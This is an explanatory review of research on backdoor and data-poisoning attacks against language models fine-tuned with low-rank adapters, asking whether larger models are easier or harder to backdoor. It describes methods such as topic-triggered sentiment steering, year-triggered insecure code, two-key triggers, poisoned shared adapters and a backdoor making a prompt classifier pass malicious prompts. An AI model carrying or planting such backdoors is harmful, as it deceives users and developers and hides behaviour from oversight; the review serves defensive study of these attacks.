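# Model size and backdoor attacks through parameter-efficient fine-tuning

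## Backdoors, sentiment steering and low-rank adapters

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a language model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, phrase, date or topic. The model otherwise works as usual. Attackers often plant backdoors during fine-tuning, when a developer further trains a general-purpose model on a smaller set of examples. A few poisoned examples can be enough. Many developers now fine-tune by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving unchanged the model's own parameters (the billions of numbers that make up the model, also called weights). A model's size is its number of parameters, and researchers disagree on whether larger models are easier to backdoor this way, harder, or about the same.

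Suppose a garden centre fine-tunes a model on 5,000 sample conversations so that it can answer customers' questions. Somebody has altered 50 of them so that the customer mentions marigolds and the reply ends in a rhyming couplet. The fine-tuned model discusses compost and pruning in plain prose, so staff who test it on ordinary questions notice nothing wrong, but when a customer asks about marigolds, the reply ends in a couplet. No code or written instruction mentions marigolds. The model learned the link during training and stores it in its weights, so nobody can find it simply by reading them.

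Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, traces backdoor attacks to BadNets. In that 2017 work, Gu and colleagues showed that small changes to training data could make an image classifier mislabel pictures containing a trigger while still classifying clean pictures accurately. The concept of a trigger has since broadened in work on language models. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list triggers based on characters, words, sentences, syntax, meaning and writing style. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, prefer to define a trigger as a class of conditional patterns rather than a single string of text.

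### Sentiment steering

A sentiment steering attack makes a model's answers on a chosen topic more negative or more positive, and the topic itself is the trigger. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) trained models to respond as if every question on the topic came with a hidden request to slant the answer. Anyone who asks about the topic unknowingly triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to insert a secret phrase into the input. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that "targeted poisoning" would be the stricter name, because the trigger is part of the question's meaning, but most of the literature still uses "backdoor".

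Sentiment steering can succeed by degrees, whereas a couplet either appears or doesn't. An answer can be somewhat negative, and negative answers can become somewhat more common. Yan and colleagues put 200 open-ended questions per topic to each model, had ChatGPT rate every answer as positive, neutral or negative, and reported the share with the polarity the attacker wanted. They mainly tested Alpaca 7B, an instruction-following model with seven billion parameters, after poisoning 1% of its training examples. Negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 44.5%, about OpenAI from 6% to 72%, and about abortion from 10% to 32%. None of these figures comes near 100%, probably because some of the questions are about plain facts or a person's achievements, which leave little room for a slant. Because the starting points differ, the rise matters more than the final level.

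Activation steering is a different technique from sentiment steering, despite the similar name. It leaves the weights unchanged and instead adds or removes a direction in the model's activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, while the model is running. Li and colleagues report that Arditi and colleagues found one such direction for refusal, and that adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Activation steering requires access to the model each time it runs, whereas poisoned fine-tuning does not, because the bias is already in the weights and is copied with them.

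### How a low-rank adapter works

Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of added or selected parameters and freezes the rest. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which has become the most common PEFT method.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large rectangular matrices. Each matrix takes in a list of $k$ numbers, $x$, and turns it into a list of $d$ numbers. Such a matrix, $W$, has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, hence $dk$ entries. LoRA freezes $W$ and sets two thin matrices beside it: $A$, with $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $B$, with $d$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and developers choose it to be far smaller than $d$ or $k$. The input takes both routes and the layer adds the results:

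$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$$

This amounts to replacing $W$ with $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that scales the adapter's effect. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the original. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together have $r(d+k)$ parameters, compared with $dk$ in $W$.

Take $d=3$, $k=4$, $r=1$ and $\alpha=2$, and suppose training has ended with these values:

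$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&1&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $B$ by $A$ gives a matrix of the same shape as $W$. Since $\alpha/r=2$, the adapted layer uses

$$W+2BA=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2&-2\\0&1&0&1\\1&5&0&-4\end{pmatrix}$$

The adapter has seven trained numbers, where full fine-tuning would have trained twelve. For the input $(1,1,0,0)$, the original matrix returns $(1,1,2)$ and the adapted one returns $(3,1,6)$. For the input $(1,0,1,0)$, both return $(3,0,1)$ because $A$ times that input is zero. A rank-1 adapter therefore responds to one feature of the input and shifts the output along one fixed direction when that feature is present. This is a simplified picture of a backdoor, since real adapters modify many matrices at once and their features and effects don't separate so neatly. Each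 further unit of rank adds at most one more feature and one more direction.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, and a rank-16 adapter for it trains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. If both dimensions double, the same rank trains only 0.4% as many, so a fixed rank usually trains a smaller share of a large model than of a small one. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the file that a developer must store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can also permanently add the adapter's product to $W$, which leaves the model's shape and speed unchanged.

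*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) kept this formula but stored the frozen weights $W$ at 4-bit precision, so that each takes one of only 16 levels, and converted them back to 16 bits for calculations. The adapter stays at 16 bits. QLoRA cut the graphics memory needed to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to less than 48, which fits on a single card. It also put adapters on every linear layer, whereas Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, so two studies can report the same rank and still train quite different numbers of parameters.

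Fine-tuning methods that need less compute made it practical to compare models across a wide range of sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) used 4-bit QLoRA, by default at rank 16, to fine-tune open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their results strictly describe models with quantized weights and a small adapter, and the researchers ask others to check whether full fine-tuning gives the same pattern.

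### Two routes for an attack

One way to plant a backdoor is to poison a dataset that an honest developer will train on. Yan and colleagues describe an attacker who publishes a dataset that a developer later adopts, or who works for a service that labels training data, and who has no control over how the developer trains or runs the model. Li and colleagues call tampering with training data the most common assumption in the current literature. Such an attacker may have to choose the poisoned examples without knowing which model will be trained on them. For the developer, moving to a larger model with the same dataset raises the risk if larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples, but is a partial defence if they resist better.

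The other route is to upload a poisoned adapter to a public hub. Adapters are small and easy to share. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, put the size of one for Llama-2-7B at about 10 megabytes, against 14 gigabytes for the model. They trained sentiment steering into an adapter advertised as a programming aid. The positivity of its answers about Joe Biden fell from 73 to 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 0.22 on a standard programming test, against 0.198 for the clean adapter, so someone who downloaded it for coding would have found that it worked.

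According to Lelle, this second attacker controls the data and the training settings and can test the adapter before publishing it, but cannot alter the base model or the user's software. The attacker can keep adding poison until the backdoor works, and can also choose the base model. Any effect of model size then matters mainly because it changes how many poisoned examples the attacker needs and what traces they leave for a defender to find. Defenders are working on detecting such traces. *LoRAScan* (2026) reports tests of a detector on 75 low-rank adapters across five models, with negative sentiment as one of three backdoor tasks.

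### What researchers measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants both to be high, and an experiment by Lelle shows that clean accuracy reveals little about ASR. The adapter was trained to classify user prompts as malicious or benign, and the backdoor made it label malicious prompts benign. With no poisoned examples in the training set, clean accuracy was 95.7% and ASR was 1.7%, which is one prompt in 60. With 25 poisoned examples, clean accuracy was again 95.7%, but ASR was 100%. These figures come from single training runs, but the difference in ASR is too large to be due to chance.

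The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poisoning rate is their share of the whole training set. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, which makes a rate of 4.4%, although the paper gives 4.2%. The same rate can mean very different counts in different studies. A rate of 1% means 520 poisoned examples in the training set that Yan and colleagues used and 50 in the sets of Bowen and colleagues. Yan and colleagues replaced clean examples with poisoned ones, keeping the total constant, whereas Lelle kept all the clean examples, so the training set grew with the poison count.

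The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears anyway. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports it alongside ASR and accuracy. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured it on 5,000 general-purpose queries, where backdoors with one-word triggers activated on between 0.8% and 1.2% of queries, depending on the model. For sentiment steering, the natural check is whether the bias spreads to a related topic. When Yan and colleagues turned a model against OpenAI, the share of negative answers about DeepMind, a rival laboratory, rose from 6.2% to 11.5%, a small spillover compared with the 66-point rise for OpenAI.

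Graded outcomes also need a baseline, because a clean model already gives some negative answers. Bowen and colleagues used an evaluator model to score each fine-tuned model's responses, then subtracted the same model's score from before fine-tuning. This difference is their main measure. It is not strictly an ASR and does not convert directly into the percentages that Yan and colleagues report.

### The question about size

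To test whether attack success rate (ASR) rises or falls as parameter count grows, one can fine-tune models of the same design but different sizes on the same data, with the same poisoned examples and training settings, and measure ASR on the same triggered inputs.

Researchers have used the term "inverse scaling" for opposite trends in how model size affects susceptibility to poisoning. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a report on a public contest, used it to mean that language models do worse on a task as they get bigger, and presented 11 datasets on which this happened. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, applied the term to larger models being *easier* to poison, which follows the contest's usage if resisting poison is the task. Bowen and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google in which the larger versions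 seemed *harder* to poison, because they had found that susceptibility rose with size in most other families. Each usage makes sense in its own paper, but a reader who assumes that both papers mean the same thing will get one result backwards. "Positive size trend" is a safer term when susceptibility rises with parameter count, and "negative size trend" when it falls.

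## The view that larger models are easier to backdoor

Larger language models usually learn a task from fewer examples than smaller ones. This may make them easier to poison, because a model that learns more from each training example should also learn more from the poisoned ones. The evidence that larger models are easier to poison comes mainly from Wan and colleagues, Yan and colleagues, and Bowen and colleagues, who between them tested models with 770 million to 72 billion parameters. They used different attacks and training methods, but most of their comparisons showed this trend.

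### Mislabelled texts in Tk-Instruct

Wan and colleagues attacked Tk-Instruct, a family of instruction-following models built on T5, an open language model from Google. They wanted a model to classify any text as positive if it mentioned a particular name (the trigger), even when the text was a hostile review or a threat. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of negative texts that the model classifies as positive once the name is inserted.

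The training data came from ten datasets, five about sentiment and five about offensive language, with roughly 500 examples each. The researchers spread 100 poisoned examples over half of the datasets, a poisoning rate of about 2%. They trained models of three sizes for ten epochs (complete passes through the training data) and tested them on 13 classification tasks not seen in training. For the attack to work, the link between the name and a positive label therefore had to carry over to new tasks, which required more than memorising the poisoned examples.

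The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of the triggered texts, more than twice the rate of the 770-million-parameter model. The 11-billion-parameter model's rate was also close to 100%, and Wan and colleagues point out that the 3-billion-parameter model's rate had left little room for an increase.

Misclassification rates stayed well below that ceiling in a variant of the attack that used only correctly labeled examples. The main experiment used negative texts falsely labeled as positive, which a careful reader of the data might spot. With 100 correctly labeled poisoned examples, the rate reached 55.6% for a larger model, compared with 24.8% for the 770-million-parameter model. Larger models also needed fewer epochs to reach a given rate.

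These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning of T5, and Wan and colleagues mention no adapter. The results therefore concern model size in general, and applying them to LoRA assumes that a small adapter would behave the same way.

Training time also affects the comparison. When Wan and colleagues stopped training the 3-billion model after two epochs instead of ten, its misclassification rate was 21.4%, while its accuracy on ordinary inputs was only 4.5 points below the final figure. The backdoor took longer to learn than the ordinary task. If larger models learn it sooner, a comparison after a few epochs will show a wide gap between model sizes, which longer training might close.

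Bowen and colleagues later criticised the study for testing only three models and including no statistical analysis. Results did vary between training runs, and the 11-billion-parameter model had an unexpectedly low rate in a run with 200 poisoned examples. The gap between 770 million and 3 billion parameters is less likely to be due to chance, since it appeared with both false and correct labels. The study also included a different attack, meant to ruin the model's output on any task, which affected the 11-billion-parameter model the least.

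### Sentiment steering from 7 to 65 billion parameters

Yan and colleagues fully fine-tuned Alpaca models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and found little difference between the two in sentiment steering. This comparison did not isolate the effect of size, because they trained the smaller model for three epochs and the larger one for five, at half the learning rate. For an appendix, they trained LoRA adapters on models of four sizes, up to 65 billion parameters, mainly because they lacked the computing power to fully fine-tune models beyond 13 billion. They took the settings from a public code repository.

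The poisoning rate was again 1%, and each attack was meant to make answers on one topic more negative. The researchers concluded that poisoning steers larger models more strongly "if the steering effect is not saturated". The table gives the percentage of negative answers from the clean model, then from the poisoned model, with the rise in percentage points in brackets.

| Parameters | Joe Biden | OpenAI | Abortion |
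|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 1.5 → 33.0 (+31.5) | 3.0 → 61.0 (+58.0) | 12.5 → 16.0 (+3.5) |
| 13 billion | 1.5 → 35.5 (+34.0) | 4.5 → 56.5 (+52.0) | 14.0 → 16.5 (+2.5) |
| 30 billion | 1.0 → 39.0 (+38.0) | 5.0 → 65.5 (+60.5) | 11.5 → 21.0 (+9.5) |
| 65 billion | 0.5 → 40.5 (+40.0) | 5.5 → 72.5 (+67.0) | 15.5 → 28.0 (+12.5) |

Only the Biden results fit the conclusion at every increase in model size. On OpenAI, the 13-billion-parameter model gave negative answers 56.5% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the 7-billion model. Saturation cannot explain this drop, because the 30- and 65-billion models went well above 61% with the same amount of poison. On abortion, the poisoned model's rate of negative answers rose slightly from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but the clean model's rate rose more, so the increase due to poisoning shrank from 3.5 to 2.5 points.

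Noise can probably explain it. Each percentage rests on 200 questions, which gives the figures for poisoned models a standard error of about 2.5 to 3.5 points, so a difference of 4.5 points between two models is unremarkable. The contrast between the smallest and largest models is more reliable. From 7 to 65 billion parameters, the rise due to poisoning grew by 8.5 points for Biden, 9 for OpenAI and 9 for abortion. These increases are almost the same even though the topics had very different starting levels, and the combined increase is about three times its standard error. However, that standard error accounts only for the choice of questions. The tables give one result for each combination of size and topic, so they don't show how much retraining the same model would change the figures.

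The increase is also modest compared with the effect of the training method. At 7 billion parameters, LoRA fell short of full fine-tuning by 11.5 points for Biden, 11 for OpenAI and 16 for abortion. Only the 65-billion model trained with LoRA roughly matched full fine-tuning at 7 billion. Under these settings, LoRA seems to have limited the poison's effect on the smaller model, and larger models made up the difference. The tables therefore support a positive size trend for this particular LoRA recipe, but a longer training run or a larger adapter might have raised the 7-billion model's results just as much.

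### A regression across eight model families

Bowen and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, April 2025) tested many more models, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. These came from eight series: Llama 2, 3 and 3.1; Qwen 1.5 and 2; Gemma 1 and 2; and Yi 1.5. The extended version, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), contains the full regression results but gives the number of models as 23.

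Each fine-tuning run used 5,000 examples and lasted five epochs, with 4-bit QLoRA at rank 16 by default and the same learning rate throughout. The poisoning rate was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, which is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 poisoned examples. The team tested every model after each epoch and repeated the procedure with three kinds of poison.

One dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. After training, the researchers gave each model 50 harmful requests and measured how far it complied. This attack has no trigger. It weakens the model's refusals in general, so anyone who makes a harmful request may benefit.

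For sentiment steering, Bowen and colleagues mixed the same kind of book passages with hostile commentary on Joe Biden, then asked the models 50 new questions about him. The topic works as a trigger in the broad sense, but they presented this as a case of careless data selection with no attacker. Because they asked only about Biden, the results don't show whether the bias was limited to him or made the models more hostile to politicians generally.

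The code dataset is the only one with a true trigger backdoor. Every prompt was a request for help with a web application and mentioned a year. Clean examples paired one year with safe code, while poisoned examples paired the following year with code that had a security flaw. A model has to keep both behaviours and choose between them by the year. The test used 100 new programming tasks, each given once with each year.

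#### How the scores work

Bowen and colleagues used a formula to convert the evaluator model's ratings into an overall score. For harmful answers, the score runs from 0 to 1. For sentiment steering, it runs from −1 (the most persuasive praise of Biden) to 1 (the most persuasive criticism). For code, it runs from −1 (good, safe code) to 1 (good code with the flaw). The *learned overall score* is the change in this score during fine-tuning, so a model that moves from −0.1 to 0.3 on sentiment has a learned overall score of 0.4.

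The researchers then fitted a regression, which estimates how the learned score changes with size while the other recorded conditions stay the same:

$$\text{learned score} = a_{\text{series}} + c_{\text{rate}} + \beta \log N$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, and the terms $a_{\text{series}}$ and $c_{\text{rate}}$ give each model series and each poisoning rate its own starting level. If all Qwen 2 models learned more from the poison than all Llama 2 models, the series terms would absorb that difference, and $\beta$ would reflect only how larger and smaller models in the same series differ. A positive $\beta$ means that susceptibility rises with size. The logarithm gives every doubling of $N$ the same predicted effect, whether from 2 to 4 billion parameters or from 35 to 70 billion.

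The table gives the estimate of $\beta$ after each epoch, with its p-value in brackets. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least this far from zero if size had no effect. Researchers usually treat p-values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Dataset | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.037 (0.033) | 0.062 (0.002) | 0.056 (0.003) | 0.061 (0.003) | 0.063 (0.001) |
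| Sentiment steering | 0.021 (0.402) | 0.032 (0.249) | 0.035 (0.081) | 0.039 (0.030) | 0.040 (0.022) |
| Code backdoor | 0.017 (0.175) | 0.029 (0.056) | 0.028 (0.065) | 0.026 (0.106) | 0.024 (0.129) |

All fifteen estimates are positive, so no dataset shows larger models learning less on average. The estimates are not independent, because those at different epochs come from the same models in the same training runs. The evidence is clear for harmful answers, moderate for sentiment steering and inconclusive for the code backdoor.

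#### How large the effect is

Multiplying a model's size by ten adds $\beta \times \log 10$ to its predicted score. The extended version does not give the base of the logarithm, but most statistical software uses natural logarithms by default. In that case, a tenfold larger model's predicted score on the harmful-answers scale, where $\beta$ is 0.063, would be 0.145 higher, or about 15% of the scale's range of 0 to 1. With base-10 logarithms, the increase would be 0.063, or about 6% of the range.

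For sentiment steering, the same calculation gives an increase of 0.092 or 0.040, and for the code backdoor 0.055 or 0.024. Both scales run from −1 to 1, so the effects are less than 5% of the range. A tenfold difference in size is about the gap between a model that runs on a good laptop and one that needs several data-centre cards. On these estimates, the larger model is somewhat more susceptible, though the smaller one is far from immune.

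Bowen and colleagues report that larger models learn harmful behaviour "more quickly". If the models differed only in speed, smaller ones should catch up as training continues, and $\beta$ should shrink. Instead, $\beta$ grew from 0.037 to 0.063 for harmful answers and from 0.021 to 0.040 for sentiment steering. The larger models were still ahead when training ended. For the code backdoor, the estimate peaked after the second epoch and then fell slightly, by much less than its margin of error.

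#### The backdoor result

The evidence for a positive size trend is weakest for the code backdoor, the attack most relevant to this view. After five epochs, its coefficient is 0.024, with a p-value of 0.129. The standard error of 0.016 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.01 to 0.06, which includes a slight decrease with size, no effect, and an increase as large as the one for sentiment steering. The experiment therefore neither establishes a size effect for backdoors nor shows that backdoors differ from the other attacks.

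Some evidence suggests that a larger sample would find an effect. When Bowen and colleagues left out Gemma 2, a family with the opposite trend, the code backdoor result became significant from the second epoch onwards. However, they chose to leave it out after seeing its results, and removing the strongest counterexample usually makes the remaining trend look firmer. The analysis is a useful check on how much the result depends on one family, but it should not replace the full result.

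Bowen and colleagues call the evidence on this point inconclusive but suggestive. Later citations can omit that caution. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes research from 2024 in which a model with 72 billion parameters picked up hidden backdoors "much more easily" than one with 1.5 billion. Those sizes match the ones in the study by Bowen and colleagues. If their study is the source, the description presents the backdoor result, which was not statistically significant, as if it were as strong as the harmful-answers result.

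#### Susceptibility or skill

Part of the measured trend may come from larger models being better writers. Bowen and colleagues designed their scores to reflect both a model's willingness to misbehave and its ability to do so. For the sentiment score, the evaluator rated from 1 to 5 how favourable each answer was to Biden, how specific it was and how persuasive it was. The score is the distance of the favourability rating from neutral, multiplied by the sum of the specificity and persuasiveness ratings.

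Two models can score differently even when the poison has shifted their opinions by the same amount. Suppose both have become "somewhat unfavourable", one step from neutral. If the smaller model's answers get 3 for specificity and 3 for persuasiveness, it scores $1 \times 6 / 20 = 0.30$, where 20 is the largest possible product. If the larger model's answers get 4 for each, it scores $1 \times 8 / 20 = 0.40$. The difference of 0.10 is larger than the regression's estimate for a tenfold increase in size, whichever logarithm the team used.

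Subtracting the score from before fine-tuning does not remove the problem. A neutral answer scores zero however well the model writes, so writing skill affects the score only once the poison has pushed the answer away from neutral. The harmful-answers score is similar, because a refusal scores zero and a compliant answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing. Including skill makes sense for measuring how much harm a poisoned model could do, but it makes it harder to tell whether larger models take up a backdoor more readily. A count of slanted answers, as in the LoRA experiments by Yan and colleagues, comes closer to measuring that, and it also rose between the smallest and largest models.

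The code score has another problem. According to the description, a useless response should score 0. But the formula in the extended version's appendix multiplies a safety term by the quality rating minus 3, so extremely poor safe code gets the top score of 1, the same as excellent code with the flaw. This may only be a printing error. If the team's software used the formula as printed, small models that write bad code could start with misleadingly high scores and appear to learn less. Counting how often the flaw appeared under each of the two years would avoid this problem and give an ordinary ASR and a false trigger rate.

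### Why larger models might learn more from poison

Wan et al. and Bowen et al. both suggest that larger models are easier to backdoor because they are more sample-efficient. They cite Kaplan et al. (2020), who found that larger language models need less data to reach the same performance. A fine-tuning set may contain thousands of ordinary examples and only 50 poisoned ones. A larger model can learn the rare pattern from those 50 examples, while a small one might not.

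Larger models could be more sample-efficient because they memorise the poisoned examples in fewer passes, or because they generalise better from examples that smaller models have also memorised. Wan and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, describing larger models as better at transferring poisoned information from one task to another. Researchers could distinguish the two by testing each model on both its poisoned training examples and new inputs containing the trigger. If models of every size reproduce the training examples but only the larger ones respond to the trigger in new inputs, generalisation explains the gap.

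Bowen and colleagues also suggest that safety training may be easier to undo in larger models. Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests and to avoid certain kinds of answer. Poisoned examples may undo some of this training, so a model that seems to learn quickly may be returning to behaviour it already had. This would fit the regression, where the attack aimed directly at refusals has by far the strongest size trend.

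Safety training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The size trends also appeared in the experiments on Tk-Instruct and Alpaca, which are built on T5 and the first generation of Llama models respectively, and those base models were released without the safety training that later chat models receive. The poisoned behaviours in those experiments, mislabelling a text and criticising a company, also don't require a model to overcome a refusal. Safety training could still have strengthened the trend for harmful answers by adding to a general effect of sample efficiency. The stronger trend could also come from the scoring, which gives more points to a model that stops refusing and writes well than to one that stops refusing and writes badly.

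Bowen and colleagues propose distinguishing between the explanations by checking whether the size trend is stronger for harmful behaviour than for benign behaviour. The rhyming couplets in the garden-centre example could serve as the benign case, because no developer trains a model to refuse them. If sample efficiency explains the trend, larger models should also learn the couplets from fewer examples. If safety training explains it, the trend should appear only for harmful answers.

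A second test is possible because the developers of several model families publish each size both before and after safety training. A researcher could poison both versions with the same examples. If the safety explanation is right, the trend with size should be much steeper in the safety-trained versions, whereas if sample efficiency is the cause, the slope should be similar in both. The researcher should measure only how often the behaviour occurs, so that better writing doesn't raise the score. It would also help to use few enough poisoned examples that the smaller models don't all reach the maximum rate.

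### Newer models and other training methods

The newest families that Bowen and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their results don't show whether the trend holds for later ones. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning attacks on instruction-tuned models, gives that trend little support. It covers 864 configurations across 12 models, three tasks, four kinds of bias and six ways of structuring the poison. Model size had the weakest association with ASR of all the factors examined. Their rank correlation was 0.05 after adjusting for the other factors (p = 0.129), on a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they always rise together.

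That estimate is positive, as the view predicts, but very small. It doesn't directly contradict the regression by Bowen and colleagues, who compared models within the same series, because a correlation across different families can hide a trend inside each one. The configurations also share a single random seed, so the benchmark doesn't show how much its results would vary across repeated runs. Still, the small estimate counts against the expectation that size dominates the outcome, particularly since the mean ASR with LoRA was 43.1%, which leaves plenty of room for larger models to be more vulnerable.

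In *PoisonForge*, full fine-tuning produced a mean ASR of 4.7%, about a ninth of the figure for LoRA, although the models were similarly useful. The paper's proposed explanation is that a low-rank adapter concentrates the training signal in few directions, where a small amount of poison keeps more of its influence. The result casts doubt on the view of Bowen and colleagues, who thought full fine-tuning was unlikely to give substantially different results from LoRA, partly because the two often perform equally well on ordinary tasks.

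Yan and colleagues had found the reverse at 7 billion parameters, where full fine-tuning made sentiment steering stronger than LoRA did. They used a different attack, a different model and probably different training settings, so both results may be correct. Either way, the training method changed the outcome more than model size did. If larger models are easier to backdoor with one adapter recipe, the same may not be true with another recipe or with full fine-tuning.

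## The view that larger models are harder to backdoor

Less evidence supports the view that larger models are harder to backdoor. Most of it comes from a 2023 experiment in which the largest of three models seemed to need more than three times as much poison as the smallest. A side experiment by Wan and colleagues and results from one of the eight model families that Bowen and colleagues tested also support this view.

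### A backdoor with two keys

If a backdoor's trigger is a single common word, users will sometimes set it off by accident. Huang, Zhao and colleagues designed the attack in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* to avoid this by requiring two common words, called keys. One key must be in the instruction, which states the task, and the other in the text the model has to work on. If either key is missing or in the wrong place, the model should behave normally.

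Huang and colleagues compared sizes by using QLoRA to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on Emotion, a dataset of 16,000 short messages, each labelled with one of six emotions. The backdoor was meant to make a model answer "joy" whatever the message said. The table gives the percentage ASR on 1,000 test messages. The figure in brackets is the highest of seven false trigger rates, which cover the different ways of leaving out or misplacing a key.

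| Poisoned examples | 7 billion | 13 billion | 30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 (3.0) | 15.9 (2.5) | 16.1 (1.8) |
| 160 (1%) | 28.1 (16.7) | 70.0 (24.4) | 50.8 (39.4) |
| 480 (3%) | 100.0 (2.1) | 89.9 (3.6) | 96.5 (2.9) |
| 800 (5%) | 98.3 (0.7) | 100.0 (1.5) | 50.3 (0.9) |
| 1,600 (10%) | 99.9 (1.7) | 98.2 (2.7) | 100.0 (1.2) |
| 2,400 (15%) | 100.0 (2.1) | 99.7 (2.5) | 99.8 (1.0) |

Accuracy on clean messages stayed between 91% and just over 94% throughout. The researchers concluded that larger models are harder to attack, because the 7-billion-parameter model reached 100% with 480 poisoned examples, while the 13-billion model needed at least 800 and the 30-billion model at least 1,600 for a similar result.

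That ranking depends on the ASR threshold used to define success. At a threshold of 98%, the three models first reach it at 480, 800 and 1,600 poisoned examples. At 95%, they first reach it at 480, 800 and 480, although the largest model's ASR then falls back below the threshold. At 85%, the attack succeeds on all three models with 480 examples. With only 160 poisoned examples, both larger models had a much higher ASR than the smallest.

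The case that the largest model is the hardest to attack therefore rests mainly on one result, its ASR of 50.3% with 800 poisoned examples. The same model reached 96.5% with fewer examples and 100% with more. The choice of test messages can't explain the dip, since 1,000 messages give a standard error of only about 1.6 points. ASR also fell in two smaller models between the same two poisoning rates, from 94.5% to 76.7% for BLOOM-7B and from 96.2% to 84.7% for GPT-J-6B, and both recovered at a poisoning rate of 10%.

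LLaMA-7B was also an unusual baseline. Huang and colleagues ran the same attack on five models with 6 to 7 billion parameters, and LLaMA-7B had the lowest attack success rate of the five at a poisoning rate of 1% and the highest at 3%. Llama 2 7B, a later model of the same size, reached 90.0% at 3%, level with LLaMA-13B and below LLaMA-30B. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the five models' success rates ranged from 28.1% to 81.5%, a wider spread than among the three LLaMA sizes.

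Each figure is the average of three evaluations, which don't capture variation between training runs. The paper doesn't give the random seeds, training steps or learning rates for each model size. The project's instructions, as copied on the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, include an example command for the 7-billion-parameter model with four epochs, a learning rate of 0.0002 and a seed of 0.

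The learning rate could matter a great deal. When Wan and colleagues cut it to a tenth in their Tk-Instruct experiment, the share of triggered texts that the 3-billion model misclassified fell from 92.8% to 29.9%, while ordinary accuracy fell by 8 points. If the LLaMA team used a lower learning rate for the 30-billion model, as developers often do for larger models, that alone could make the model look resistant to poisoning.

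### Whether more parameters need more poison

Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models need more data because fine-tuning has to adjust all of their parameters to memorise the backdoor. This doesn't match their method, since QLoRA freezes the original parameters and trains only an adapter. A larger model has a larger adapter at the same rank, so a similar argument might still apply to the adapter's parameters. But the larger models learned the ordinary task from the same 16,000 messages as well as the smallest did, so their adapters were not generally short of data.

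The explanation is also undercut by an experiment on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when every parameter does change. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the same 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models also trained on more clean text, so the poison was a much smaller share of their data. The backdoor only had to make the model produce gibberish, which may be easier to learn than a two-key rule. Still, if more parameters always required more poison, the attack should have weakened as the models grew.

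With adapters, larger models may even be easier to backdoor. Li and colleagues tried to reproduce BadAgent, an attack on models that use software tools, and found that LoRA could not effectively implant the backdoor in models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The original work had used QLoRA and a related adapter method on models with 6 to 13 billion. The two sets of experiments differ in more than model size, so this is weak evidence for such a trend, but it still counts against the idea that smaller models are easier to backdoor.

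### Learning when not to respond

Unlike many simpler backdoors, the two-key attack uses counter-examples. For every poisoned example, Huang and colleagues added five correctly labelled examples in which one key was missing or the keys were in the wrong places. A training set with 480 poisoned examples therefore had 2,400 counter-examples. The model had to learn to distinguish the arrangement of keys that called for "joy" from these other cases.

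The attack was far easier without counter-examples. LLaMA-7B reached an ASR of 99.9% with just 160 poisoned examples, compared with 28.1% with counter-examples included. But the model had learned a simpler rule than the intended one. The key in the message alone set off the backdoor 99.7% of the time, whereas the key in the instruction alone did so 1.5% of the time. Adding only two of the five kinds of counter-example lowered ASR to 39.6%.

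So 160 examples were plenty for the smallest model to link a word with a label, but it needed more to learn when the link did not apply. The size comparison measures how quickly models learn this whole rule, so the result may not hold for a backdoor with one trigger and no exceptions.

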